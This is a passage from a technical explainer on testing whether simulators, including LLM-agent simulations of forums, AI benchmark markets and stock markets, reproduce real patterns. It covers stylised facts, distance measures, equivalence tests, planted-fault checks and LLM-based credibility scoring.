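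Since the chosen facts decide which versions survive, only a new regularity from the fourth step can provide an independent test. The surviving versions can also be hard to interpret. Fagiolo and colleagues consider a labour-market model that produces a Beveridge curve whether unions are weak or strong. They ask what comparing the two settings can teach us about the real economy, since each describes a different possible economy. The forum's owners would face this problem in practice if half the surviving simulators predicted that the new ranking reduces hostility and half predicted that it increases it. Even if every simulator reproduced the reference patterns well, the owners could not use those patterns to tell which prediction is right.

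Werker and Brenner's related method calibrates first. Modellers use existing evidence to set a range for each setting, leaving it wide where the evidence is poor, and then weight each version of the model by how often its output is compatible with the data. They look for characteristics that the surviving versions share, on the theory that the real system probably has them too. Fagiolo and colleagues warn that this can go badly wrong if all the initial versions are seriously flawed.

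In the more specific history-friendly approach, modellers study one industry in detail, build its history into the agents and starting conditions, and check whether the simulation follows the same course. One well-known model covers the computer industry's move from mainframes to personal computers. Fagiolo and colleagues object that this model captures only one company, IBM. They cite a colleague who would rather explain how leaves fall in general than how one leaf fell from one tree. They also point out that a real history happened only once, so nobody knows whether it was typical of what could have happened. A simulated forum might match last year's events by luck, or miss them because last year was unusual.

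### Patterns that make poor tests

Some patterns are poor tests because almost any model reproduces them. Nelson and Winter's 1982 model of economic growth, built on firms that search for better techniques, matched the broad movements of output, capital, labour and wages. Fagiolo and colleagues note that conventional growth models also match these movements, despite having very different assumptions. The problem is worse for a model with many adjustable settings, which may be able to produce nearly any result.

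Fagiolo and colleagues cite a related warning from the economist William Brock that many stylised facts describe a stable distribution, such as a few huge firms and many small ones, but contain no information about how it came about. Unequal participation in a forum is one such fact. A better test is whether this month's busiest commenters are still the busiest next month, because two simulators with the same inequality can differ on this.

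Correlated patterns can lead evaluators to count the same evidence more than once. The Gini coefficient, the share of comments from the busiest 20% and the share of people who comment only once all summarise the distribution of comments per person, so a simulator that gets one right will probably get the others nearly right. If each has a likelihood ratio of 3, multiplying them as if they were independent gives 27, when the true combined ratio may be close to 3. Evaluators can check for correlation by running many versions of the simulator and seeing whether the same versions pass each test.

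Other facts are true only of a particular time or place. Economists often pool growth rates from many countries as if one process had produced them all, but Fagiolo and colleagues point out that nobody can be sure it did. The forum's owners avoid some of this problem by using their own records instead of Reddit's, but their users may still have changed since the earlier ranking change two years ago.

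The facts themselves may be in dispute. Historians and economists still argue about whether an inferior technology can become the standard. Even undisputed data reflect what somebody thought worth collecting. Governments began to gather national figures on household spending and business investment only after Keynes had published a theory that needed them. A forum's records will also have gaps if moderators delete the worst comments before anybody counts them, and a simulator that matches those records will be more polite than the forum really was.

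Reproducing a pattern that the modellers wrote into the rules does not test a simulator. The planning simulation gave its planner, but not the firms in its market, a map of which industries supply which others. It also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, and in a typical world 40.7% of industries in the market version had no firms. Fernández Salguero concludes that the planner's victory is weak evidence about real economies. The rules of such a program are easier to inspect than those of a language model, whose training data may also have described the pattern.

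Developers may be tempted to choose patterns after seeing the results, which can make a bad simulator look good. Suppose a bad simulator has a 10% chance of reproducing any given pattern, and its developers try 20 independent ones. On average it will reproduce about two, compared with about 18 for a good simulator, and it has an 88% chance of reproducing at least one. If the developers publish two successes and omit the rest, readers who apply the likelihood ratio of 9 to each will multiply the odds that the simulator is good by 81.

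A list of patterns that a whole field has agreed on would leave less room for this. Heine, Meyer and Strangfeld (2005) recommend stylised facts as a common point of reference for comparing models, partly because simulation gives modellers so much freedom. But modellers will learn to build simulators that reproduce everything on an agreed list, so at least some tests should use patterns they did not know about in advance.

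### A simulator with few facts to check

For some systems, researchers have hardly any settled facts to compare a simulator with. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates one such system, the market around AI benchmarks, which are the standard tests developers use to compare their models. Each month, six developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. An evaluator publishes their scores, 51 groups of customers choose between the developers, and funders, a regulator and the media respond. The decisions of the developers, funders and regulator are made by language models in one version of the simulator and by fixed rules in another.

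Dave and colleagues studied the effect of keeping benchmarks private. In the runs with LLM agents, making every benchmark private narrowed the gap between score and customer satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three. One might expect the gap to narrow, because developers can't easily prepare for a test they have not seen.

The reason is that the simulator's private benchmarks weight skills slightly differently from the public ones. For example, suppose a simplified medical benchmark gives 65% of its weight to knowledge and 35% to reasoning. A developer's model that rates 0.5 on knowledge and 0.7 on reasoning would score 0.57. If the private version changes the weights to 55% and 45%, the score rises to 0.59, although customers are using the same model. If the public score already overstated the model's ability, the private score overstates it further.

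Dave and colleagues checked the simulator as an instrument separately from this finding. At the instrument level, they recorded where each setting came from and designed the program so that no agent's prompt could contain hidden information, such as a competitor's true abilities. They also listed five patterns that the simulator produces. Three are there by design:

- Benchmarks become too easy and the evaluator replaces them.
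- Scores and satisfaction drift apart where developers invest too heavily.
- A developer loses customers for a long time after a serious incident.

The other two patterns emerge without a rule specifying them. The market tends to concentrate on one leader, and early accidents have lasting effects. As a result, the same developer can finish with from about 7% to 74% of the market, depending on the seed. Dave and colleagues do not claim that either pattern matches the real AI market. None of the five is therefore a held-out reference pattern, and together they show only that the simulator behaves reasonably.

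Another instrument check used an event that Dave and colleagues compare with the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of January 2025. In month 25, the simulation included an announcement that a developer of freely available models had caught up with the leaders at about a tenth of the cost. The agents mentioned the news in their reasoning, but the direction of their budget changes varied between reruns, so Dave and colleagues drew no conclusion about their response. Someone could turn this check into a proper held-out test by using data on how real developers changed their research spending in the months after DeepSeek's release.

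The checks on the finding itself were more extensive:

- Agents following fixed rules produced a change in the same direction on 12 of the 13 benchmarks.
- The three benchmarks whose gap widened did so in all ten LLM runs. When private benchmarks kept the public weights, each benchmark's gap widened in only 40% to 70% of runs, which points to the weights as the cause.
- Two other language models, with three seeds each, put the different levels of privacy in the same order.
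- A different set of opening benchmarks changed the result. With a test of specialist knowledge among them, the gap on the medical and legal benchmarks never widened in the rule-based runs.

These are good reasons to believe that the finding follows from the simulator's assumptions and not from a quirk of one language model, but they aren't evidence that the assumptions are true. Both versions use the same scoring rules, so we can't find a mistake in those rules by comparing the two versions. Dave and colleagues also chose the weight of each skill in each benchmark themselves.

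Dave and colleagues limit their claims to the direction of each effect and the order of the conditions, and do not present the sizes as predictions. Nobody can observe the same AI market with all its benchmarks made private, and outsiders can't see developers' true capabilities or how they divide their research budgets. Dave and colleagues therefore call the simulator a "hypothesis generator rather than a predictor". The hypothesis is that making a benchmark private backfires when the private version gives more credit to skills that developers have already concentrated on. To test it, researchers would have to find out whether any real benchmark has a private version like that.

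## Measuring whether simulated and real patterns agree

The forum's owners have chosen their patterns, but they still need a rule for deciding whether a simulated figure agrees with a real one. These rules range from checking that both figures moved in the same direction to comparing their whole paths over time. The same simulator can pass some of these rules and fail others.

### Signs, ranges and moments

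Under the loosest rule, a simulator passes if a pattern appears at all, or if an effect has the right sign. This rule suits claims about direction, such as those Dave and colleagues make about their simulated benchmark market. Evaluators can also count correct signs across many effects, as the net directional score does for simulated experiments. Guessing gets a sign right half the time, so a single correct sign is weak evidence. Guessing also gets at least eight out of ten independent signs right about 5% of the time.

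A stricter rule requires the simulated value to fall inside the range measured in the real system. Noisy records make this test easier to pass because they widen the range. The owners also have to decide whether every run must fall inside the range or only the average. If 2% of replies are hostile in half of a simulator's runs and 22% in the other half, the average of 12% matches the real rate, but no single run resembles a normal month.

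The method of simulated moments combines several statistics into one distance. A moment here is any summary statistic, such as an average or a variance. If g is the list of gaps between simulated and real moments, and gᵀ is the same list written as a row, then

distance = gᵀ W g

The weighting matrix W sets how much each gap counts. The usual choice is the inverse of the real moments' covariance matrix. It gives less weight to moments that the data measure imprecisely, and it allows for moments that tend to move together. With two moments, the distance becomes

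(z₁² + z₂² − 2ρz₁z₂) / (1 − ρ²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the gaps in standard errors and ρ is the correlation between the two measurements.

Suppose the two moments are the Gini coefficient and the share of comments from the busiest 20%, with a correlation of 0.8. If the simulator is two standard errors too high on both, the distance is 4.4. If it is two standard errors too high on one and two too low on the other, the distance is 40, because real figures this strongly correlated rarely deviate that far in opposite directions. A correct simulator would exceed 6.0 only about 5% of the time, so it could easily produce the first result but not the second.

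*Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (Habtemariam and Lee, 2026) uses seven moments of a price series: its variance, the heaviness of its tails, and five correlations between earlier and later values, which pick up regularities such as volatility clustering. After tuning a simulator to minimise the distance between simulated and real moments, modellers can still test the distance that remains. If the simulator is correct and the data are plentiful, this distance roughly follows a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of moments minus the number of tuned settings. One of Habtemariam and Lee's models has four settings, which leaves three degrees of freedom, and a distance above 7.8 would be grounds for rejecting it. Their other model has seven settings, which leaves no degrees of freedom, so it can't be tested this way with the same moments.

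### Distributions and time paths

Two distributions can have the same average and variance and still look very different. Three common measures compare the whole distribution:

- The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, max |F(x) − G(x)|, where F(x) and G(x) are the shares of real and simulated values at or below x.
- The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the probabilities p and q with their midpoint m = (p + q)/2. It equals ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.
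- The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Measures of the distance between simulated and real distributions can disagree badly. Suppose half the real users write one comment a month and half write two. In simulator A, half write one and half write three. In simulator B, half write one and half write 200. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic and the Jensen-Shannon divergence are both 0.5 for both simulators, because neither depends on how far the wrong comment counts are from the real ones. The Wasserstein distance is 0.5 comments for A and 99 for B. However, a few extreme users can dominate the Wasserstein distance.

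*SimBench* (2025) uses another measure, the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It converts this distance into a score for how much better a language model predicts people's answers than a baseline that gives every answer the same probability.

Comparing one variable at a time can miss errors in how variables combine. A simulated forum could have the right number of heavy posters and the right number of hostile users, but make them the same people when in the real forum they are mostly different people. For this reason, *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) checks whether traits vary together as they do in people, in addition to measuring the Wasserstein distance for each trait.

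None of these measures considers the order of events. If someone shuffles a year of daily price changes, the distribution stays the same but the volatility clustering disappears. The GSL-div, short for generalised subtracted L-divergence, is a measure for time paths. As *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods* (2019) explains, it converts each series into symbols, treats every short window as a word and compares how often the words occur. For words of a given length, the core of the measure is

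2H(m) − H(p) − H(q), where H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p and q are the word frequencies in the real and simulated series, and m is again their midpoint. The full measure adds a correction for small samples and takes a weighted average over several word lengths.

For example, suppose U is a day when activity rises and D is a day when it falls. The real forum follows the pattern UUDDUUDD and the simulated one UDUDUDUD, both repeating indefinitely. Each letter makes up half of both series, so one-letter words give a divergence of 0. But the real series contains UU, UD, DD and DU equally often, while the simulated one contains only UD and DU, so two-letter words give a divergence of 0.62. Because the divergence depends on how often each word occurs and not on when, the simulator only has to reproduce the typical sequences, not their dates.

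Another measure for time paths, the Markov information criterion, fits a simple predictive model to the simulated series. It then measures how much worse that model predicts the real series than a model fitted to the real series does.

Habtemariam and Lee tested whether four distance measures could be used to recover known settings. They ran two economic models with chosen settings, treated the output as real data, and searched for the settings that minimized each distance. In the market model, traders switch between forecasting rules, and in the growth model, firms search for better technologies. The table shows the lowest average error they obtained with each measure. The two columns use different scales.

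| Measure | Error in recovered settings, market model | Error in recovered settings, growth model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated moments | 0.33 | 6.59 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.82 | 2.39 |
| GSL-div | 0.28 | 3.39 |
| Markov information criterion | 0.23 | 7.36 |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic was by far the worst measure for the market simulator and the best for the growth simulator. These results come from the best of several search methods, each run only five times, so some of the ordering may be due to chance. Even so, a measure that works for one simulator may not work for another.

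### Why "no significant difference" is not agreement

Many evaluators compare simulated and real data with a significance test and count the simulator as realistic if the test finds no difference. *ThreadBench* (Yu, Yu et al., 2026) applies this rule to simulated Reddit threads, comparing them with real ones on 12 measures, such as reply depth and variation in comment length. A simulator passes a measure if neither a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test nor a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one group's values tend to be larger, finds a difference at the 5% level.

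Yu and colleagues prove that if the simulated and real distributions differ at all, the chance of passing the test falls to zero as the samples grow. A significance test should behave this way, but this makes it an odd standard of realism, because no simulator matches reality exactly. Every simulator fails with enough data, and a poor one may pass if the evaluator collects very little. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a pass does not prove the distributions identical, and they also report how far apart the distributions are.

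The same problem affects comparisons between versions of a simulator. Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model*, tested seven pairs of settings in the growth model and found significantly different growth in six. They interpret the exception as saturation, meaning that restricting the spread of knowledge further no longer affects growth. That may be right, but the difference could also have been too small for the test to detect. They did run the model until its confidence intervals were narrower than a preset width, which limits how large a difference they could have missed.

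An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first chooses a margin Δ, the largest difference that would not matter. The test assumes that the true difference is at least Δ in either direction, and the simulator passes only if the data reject this assumption. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one for whether the difference is above −Δ and one for whether it is below +Δ. At the 5% level, the simulator passes if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. Too little data makes the interval too wide to fit within the margin, so the simulator fails.

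The simulator's purpose should determine the margin. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) suggests a margin of 0.01 when comparing human and simulated effects on answers between 0 and 1. If the answers are yes or no and split evenly, showing agreement within this margin takes about 27,000 human answers in each condition, and as many simulated ones, even when the two measured effects are identical.

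*Shachi* (2025), a framework for building simulations with LLM agents, uses equivalence tests to check whether rebuilt versions of three existing simulations behave like the originals, with 30 runs per condition. On one number-pattern task, the original was right 96.9% of the time and the rebuilt version 97.7%. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. It excludes zero, so the versions almost certainly differ, but the whole interval is far inside the 5-point margin for equivalence.

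In a simulated auction, the rebuilt agent's skill rating was about 1.0 lower than the original's, with an interval from 0.2 to 1.8 lower. It passed the equivalence test because this interval fell within the margin of 2.0. But the standard deviation of the ratings between runs was about 1.7 to 2.1, roughly as large as the margin. An equivalence test can be as lenient as a significance test if its margin is wide enough. The framework's developers also tested only one simulation at each of three levels of complexity, because 30 runs of every simulation would have cost too much.

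### One forum, four verdicts

As a made-up example, suppose the busiest 10% of users on the real forum wrote 67, 68, 69, 70, 70, 71, 72 and 73% of the comments in eight different months. The average is 70% and the standard deviation is 2 percentage points. In 20 simulated runs of a month each, the average is 72% and the standard deviation is 1 point. The owners decided beforehand that an error of less than 4 points would not affect their decision.

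The gap between the averages is 2 points, with a standard error of

√(2²/8 + 1²/20) ≈ 0.74 points

To find the noise floor, the owners also compare the real forum with itself. They compare the average of four of the eight months with the average of the other four, and there are 70 ways to pick the first four. Alternatively, they can draw one sample of 8 months and another of 20 from the real records, allowing repeats, to match the sample sizes in the actual comparison.

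| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Significance test | p ≈ 0.03 | The averages differ |
| Equivalence test, margin of 4 points | 90% interval from 0.6 to 3.4 points | Close enough |
| Four real months against the other four | A gap of 2 points or more in 16 of 70 splits | Within the noise |
| Real samples of 8 and 20 months | A gap of 2 points or more about 1% of the time | Outside the noise |

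The significance test checks whether the simulator is exactly right on average, which it almost certainly isn't. This is compatible with the equivalence test's finding that the error is small enough for the owners' purpose. The equivalence result is more useful to the owners.

The two real-against-real comparisons differ because an average of four months is noisier than an average of eight or 20. A gap of 2 points is therefore not unusual between halves of the real data, but it is very unusual between samples of the right size. The matched comparison is effectively another significance test, so it agrees with the earlier one, as expected.

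*GEMCo* (2026), which builds a stand-in for confidential counselling conversations, uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare 86 artificial conversations with 124 real ones. It first estimates the noise in this measure by splitting the real conversations into two halves of 62. It then draws real samples of 86 and 124 instead, the sizes of the two sets being compared. This narrows the noise band, and every divergence between artificial and real conversations is above the band's 95th percentile.

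Suppose the forum's owners have only three months of records, with shares of 68, 70 and 72%. The gap is still 2 points, but the significance test now gives a p-value of about 0.22, so it finds no significant difference. The 90% interval runs from about −1.3 to 5.3 points, so the equivalence test fails. Losing most of the data makes the simulator look worse on the equivalence test, as it should, but better on the significance test.

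A noise floor also helps interpret distances that have no obvious scale. *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior* (Xia, Kuang and Hu, 2026) simulated people's daily activities during a heatwave. Basing the agents on real data reduced the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the simulated and real activity patterns from 0.047 to 0.013. A divergence of 0.013 would be excellent if two groups of real people typically differed by 0.012, but poor if they differed by 0.001.

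### One real history

The owners can estimate the simulator's average more precisely by running it more times, but they still have only one history of the real forum to compare it with. In the eight-month example, replacing 20 runs with an unlimited number would reduce the standard error only from 0.74 to 0.71 points.

Many runs are still worthwhile for comparing two versions of a simulator, such as the old and new rankings. *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* (Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated economy, using a program that added runs to each experiment until the confidence interval was narrow enough to show the smallest effect of interest. This took an average of about 1,450 to 14,000 runs, depending on the experiment and the statistic, whereas modellers often use only 50 or 100.

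When the real system provides only a single value, such as the size of its one crash, the evaluator can rank it among the simulated values. If the simulator is right, the real value is equally likely to have any rank. With 20 runs, it will be the lowest or the highest of the 21 values with probability 2/21, or almost 10%. So even a real crash larger than all 20 simulated ones is not significant at the 5% level, which would require at least 39 runs.

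A simulator can also pass this test because its results vary widely between runs. In Dave and colleagues' benchmark market, one developer's final share varied so much between random seeds that almost any real market share would fall inside the simulated range. Finding the real share in that range would therefore be weak evidence for the simulator.

Averaging the runs before comparing them with real data can hide the pattern being tested. If every simulated market crashes once, but at a different time, the average path shows no crash. It is better to calculate a statistic, such as the size of the largest fall, for each run and then compare those values with the real one.

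### Several patterns and one score

A perfect simulator tested on several patterns can still fail some significance tests by chance. When Yu and colleagues compared pairs of samples of 150 real threads, the samples passed both tests on a given measure 94.3% of the time. If the 12 measures were independent, a pair of real samples would pass on all of them only about half the time (0.943¹² ≈ 0.49). The measures are probably correlated, which makes passing on all 12 more likely, but evaluators should still expect occasional failures.

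With equivalence tests, a simulator that is outside the margin on even one pattern has at most about a 5% chance of passing every test, however many tests there are. But a good simulator will often fail at least one test because there is too little data.

Many evaluators prefer to combine the results into one score. In a plain average, several good results can offset a terrible one. A geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores, gives low scores more weight but still doesn't show which ones are low.

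*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that play the customer of an AI agent, asking it to build things such as web apps or games and responding to its work. It scores these simulated users from 0 to 100 on three levels: how closely their ranking of agents matches that of real users, how closely their behavior as a population matches that of real users, and how closely each one keeps to the goals and manner of the person it imitates. One simulator scored 47, 87 and 83, and another scored 57, 79 and 74. Their geometric means are almost equal, at 70 and 69, but a company comparing agents should choose the second simulator, while one studying user behavior should choose the first.

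### Testing the test with planted faults

Real data should usually pass a test of realism, as they did for Yu and colleagues. Evaluators also need to know whether the test detects bad simulators, because a test that passed everything would always pass real data. The simplest way to check is to damage a simulator on purpose and see whether its score drops.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether scores could detect ten faults in simulated users. They extracted a profile of the user from each real session and had a language model replay the session with a new agent, once normally and once with a fault. The faults included approving broken work, stopping too early, stating all requirements at the start, pursuing a different goal and favouring a particular agent. For population-level scores, they drew 200 samples of 100 sessions each and counted a fault as detected if the score fell in at least about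 97.5% of the samples. For scores of individual sessions, they required the 95% confidence interval for the average fall to lie above zero.

They tested four existing sets of metrics, which detected six, five, six and none of the ten faults. Their own set detected all ten, but they designed it in response to gaps in the others, so new faults would be a fairer test. The criterion is also lenient, because a set counts as detecting a fault if any one of its metrics responds reliably, even if only slightly. Their best metric for early stopping, for example, scored the normal session above the faulty one in just 56% of pairs, counting ties as half.

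The population-level metrics are the closest to the system-level checks in this field, although these simulated users talk only to an agent and never to each other. Zhou and colleagues calculate four such scores. The most sensitive compares how often users take different actions, such as reporting a bug or asking for a change:

score = 100 × Σ min(simulated share, real share)

This score is 100 × (1 − total variation distance). The other three scores compare features such as message length, reactions to an agent's errors, and how much of the information comes from the user.

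The action score reliably detected only three of the ten faults: approving broken work, stating everything at the start, and staying dissatisfied whatever the agent did. The average of the four population scores detected only the second of these. Some misses are unsurprising, since a user can pursue the wrong goal with a normal mix of actions.

When simulated users were deliberately made to stop too early, the action score rose by 18 points on average, and the faulty population scored higher than the normal one in every draw. Zhou and colleagues explain that their normal simulated users already talked for longer than real ones, so cutting them short offset that error and brought the totals closer to the real data.

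Something similar may have happened with another fault, approving broken work. When every simulated user had this fault, the action score separated faulty populations from normal ones perfectly. But when only a quarter had it, the faulty population scored higher than the normal one about 86% of the time. The normal simulated users may have complained more than real people do, in which case adding some who never complained would have brought the average closer to real behavior. An evaluator who tested only populations where every user had the fault would have concluded that the metric worked perfectly.

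Human raters did not do much better. When they saw a normal and a faulty session side by side, they picked out the faulty one 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The action score was also less reliable with fewer sessions. It ranked the normal population above the one that approved broken work in all draws with 100 sessions per population, but in only 85% of draws with ten. Before planting a fault, an evaluator should compare the undamaged simulator with real data. The tests should then include mild versions of the fault and use samples as large as those in the real evaluation.

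### A language model as the judge

Some researchers would hand the whole judgement to a language model. AutoCred, which Shrikant, Andelfinger and Cai (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Credibility Scoring for Simulation Models from Raw Time-Series via Automatic Visualization*, describe, takes a written description of a simulation and the output of several runs. It has seven steps, and the language model behind all of them is ChatGPT-5.1:

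1. Turn the description into a structured list of assumptions and expected behaviours.
2. Choose indicators of credibility and give each a weight.
3. Write a program that plots the output.
4. Note what the plots show.
5. Score each indicator from 0 to 1 for each run.
6. Check that the indicators, weights and scores are consistent, and correct them if necessary.
7. Combine the scores.

The score of a run is Σ wₖsₖ, where wₖ is the weight of indicator k, sₖ is its score and the weights add up to 1. The final score is the average over runs, which Shrikant and colleagues report as a percentage.

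Shrikant and colleagues also tested AutoCred on simulations with planted faults. A simulation of wolves and sheep scored 94 to 95% when both species survived, and 9 to 11% with settings that made the wolves die out. Simulated flocks of birds scored 94 to 96% with sensible settings, and 10 to 31% with four kinds of distorted rules. The scores hardly changed when they repeated the assessment seven times. In a separate test on 50 snapshots of simulated swarms, AutoCred's judgements agreed with human labels much better than chance.

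These faults are easy to see in a plot. A harder test used GARCH(1,1), a standard formula for generating returns with volatility clustering. Real share prices also show a leverage effect, in which a fall raises later volatility more than an equally large rise does. GARCH(1,1) cannot produce this effect because it treats rises and falls alike. The simulation scored 96 to 97% when the description did not require a leverage effect, and still scored 84 to 87% when it did, even though the effect was missing.

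When the description also stated that the data came from a symmetric GARCH(1,1) model, the score rose further, to 91–93%. Shrikant and colleagues consider this correct, since AutoCred is meant to judge a simulation by its stated assumptions. But it is the wrong behaviour for someone who wants to know whether a simulated market resembles a real one, because a missing pattern is just as serious when the modellers admit that their model can't produce it.

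AutoCred also adds the average of all the runs to the set it evaluates. In the wolf and sheep simulation, the populations may peak at different times in different runs, so the average can be much flatter than any single run.

The more basic limit is that AutoCred compares the simulation with a description rather than real data, so a simulation that faithfully follows an inaccurate description will still get a high score. Shrikant and colleagues do not intend it to replace experts. It could save experts time by finding runs that have obviously gone wrong, but the forum's owners would still have to compare the remaining runs with their own records.

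## Tests against known regularities of markets, economies and citation networks

Financial markets have the best-established list of reference patterns. Cont (2001), in *Empirical properties of asset returns*, collected 11 stylised facts about returns, which are the proportional changes in a price from one day or minute to the next. Economists usually calculate a return as ln(new price / old price). These are the facts that simulated markets most often have to reproduce:

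| Fact | What to calculate | Result in real markets |
|---|---|---|
| Fat tails | Hill index of the largest returns | About 3 |
| No autocorrelation | Correlation between a return and an earlier return | Close to 0 |
| Volatility clustering | Correlation between the size of a return and the size of an earlier return, ignoring signs | Positive, and falls slowly as the gap between them grows |
| Leverage effect | Correlation between a return and the square of a later return | Negative |
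| Volume and volatility | Correlation between the size of a return and the number of shares traded | Positive |

To calculate the Hill index, an evaluator sorts the returns by size, ignoring their signs, and keeps the largest 5%. If there are K of these, x₁ to x_K, and x₀ is the next largest return, then

index = K / [ln(x₁/x₀) + … + ln(x_K/x₀)]

For example, if x₀ is 2% and the four larger returns are 2.2, 2.5, 2.9 and 4%, the index is 2.9. A lower index means a fatter tail. When the index is 3, returns above a high threshold become eight times (2³) rarer each time the threshold doubles. Under a bell curve, doubling the threshold from two to four standard deviations makes them about 700 times rarer.

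Kurtosis is a simpler measure of fat tails. It is the average fourth power of the returns after rescaling them to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and "excess kurtosis" is kurtosis minus 3.

Cont's list of 11 stylized facts needs checking against recent data. Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Cont's stylized facts for modern stock markets*, looked for the 11 facts in the stock prices of large American companies in 2018 and 2019 and found evidence for eight. A simulator of a modern market may therefore be accurate even if it doesn't reproduce one of the other three.

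### What rule-based markets reproduce

Rule-based market models reproduced some of these facts long before LLM agents existed. In Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi's 1999 model, fundamentalists buy shares that look cheap compared with their underlying value and sell those that look expensive. Noise traders follow the price trend and each other's mood. Traders switch between the groups depending on which strategy has been more profitable, and the market becomes turbulent when too many are noise traders.

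The model produced fat tails and volatility clustering, although the news about the share's value followed a bell curve and had no clustering. Both patterns therefore had to come from the trading. Random bidding is apparently not enough to produce them, since Ishbulatov (2026) notes in *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* that random bidders like Gode and Sunder's reproduce neither pattern.

A newer rule-based market shows how much the usual pass conditions can miss. *Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (Hashimoto, 2025) used 200 agents to study what makes the tails fat. In the basic version, agents expect the price to return to the share's underlying value, with some random error. Hashimoto then added three components in every combination: a few very rich traders, trend-following, and moods that spread between traders.

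For each of the eight versions, Hashimoto searched for the settings that brought the largest 5% of returns closest to those of 18 Tokyo stocks, measured minute by minute from 2015 to 2021. Hashimoto measured closeness by the optimal-transport distance, here a squared form of the Wasserstein distance.

| Statistic | Real stocks | Basic version | All three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill index | 2.95 | 4.03 | 2.95 |
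| Distance from the real tails (× 10⁻⁴) | 8.57 (between real stocks) | 141.57 | 6.06 |
| Correlation of return size with volume | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Correlation of return sizes 1 minute apart | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Correlation of return sizes 10 minutes apart | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Correlation of return sizes 30 minutes apart | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The full version's tail is closer to the tails of the real stocks than those tails are, on average, to each other. But the tail was not a held-out pattern, and the search tried hundreds of combinations of settings for the full version and only six for the basic one. Comparing versions with the same number of adjustable settings is fairer. Adding rich traders to the basic version cuts the distance from 142 to 88, and adding them to a version with trend-following cuts it from 13 to 8.

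Hashimoto also checked three conditions from earlier work, which require the kurtosis, the volume correlation and the correlations between return sizes to be positive. The full version passes all three, even though the search did not use them. But its volume correlation is less than a sixth of the real one and no better than the basic version's. The basic version also exactly matches the real correlation between return sizes at a one-minute gap, so matching that number is poor evidence of realism. The basic version fails only at longer gaps, where the correlation disappears instead of fading slowly.

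Hashimoto acknowledges that several statistics are weaker than in real data and suggests that the model lacks some behaviour, such as traders changing strategy or trading rarely. All eight versions would have failed if the condition had been a volume correlation near 0.45 instead of one above zero.

### Stock markets with LLM agents

*TwinMarket* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a Chinese stock market with 100 GPT-4o agents instead of rule-based ones. It bases the agents on 639 real users of an investment site, including habits such as selling winning shares too early. The agents read news, post on a forum and trade ten share indexes, and their orders set the prices. The main run covers five months of 2023, or about 100 trading days.

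Yang and colleagues compare four patterns with historical data and conclude that TwinMarket reproduces them all: fat tails, the leverage effect, a link between volume and returns, and volatility clustering. They judge the first three mainly from plots. For volatility clustering, they fit a GARCH model, in which

tomorrow's variance = ω + α × (today's return)² + β × (today's variance)

The sum α + β is the share of a burst of volatility that remains the next day. At 0.95, half of the burst is left after about 14 trading days. Yang and colleagues find that the sum is close to 1, as it is in real markets.

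This evidence is weak. The largest 5% of an index's returns over 100 days are just five numbers, and a GARCH model fitted to so few days is imprecise. The market's rules also prevent prices from moving more than 10% a day, and the run stops early if a price becomes too volatile, so the rules partly determine how fat the tails can be. Yang and colleagues call a weak autocorrelation in negative returns the leverage effect, which is not the usual meaning of the term. They do not appear to have tuned the simulator to the four patterns, but they also didn't test whether a cruder simulator would reproduce them.

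They also ran 1,000 agents and compared the simulated index with the real one. The correlation was 0.77, but they report a "max cross-correlation" of 0.9998 with no time lag. The two figures should agree, so the second was probably calculated without subtracting the averages. If so, it is weak evidence of a match, because a simulated price that never moved would also score 0.9998 against a real index with a standard deviation of 2% of its average. Even the 0.77 is hard to interpret, because the agents could read real news from the same months.

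To examine where the fat tails in such a market might come from, Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek for trading decisions and fitted a simple statistical trader to the answers. This trader followed trends, copied others and sold winners, much as people do. But in a minimal market where orders moved the price moderately, returns had an excess kurtosis of about 0, as in a normal distribution. When Itkin made the price respond more strongly to orders, the excess kurtosis rose above 7 with the same trader. Fat tails can therefore depend on how strongly the price responds to orders, a setting unrelated to how human the agents are. This market was much simpler than TwinMarket, so the result does not show what caused TwinMarket's tails.

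*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested the switching between strategies that drives Lux and Marchesi's model. Li and colleagues had 32 LLM agents trade five American stocks through 2024. Every ten trading days, each agent chose between trading on company accounts and trading on price trends. The prompts covered every combination of four tendencies, and each tendency was given to 16 agents. For each tendency, Li and colleagues tested whether the agents with it switched more in line with behavioural finance than the 16 without it. They repeated this with four language models.

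| Tendency | LLMs that passed, out of four | Rule-based agents |
|---|---|---|
| Staying with a strategy after losses | 4 | Passed |
| Joining the majority | 1 | Passed |
| Switching to the strategy that earned more | 1 | Passed |
| Turning to company accounts when prices look wrong | 0 | Passed |

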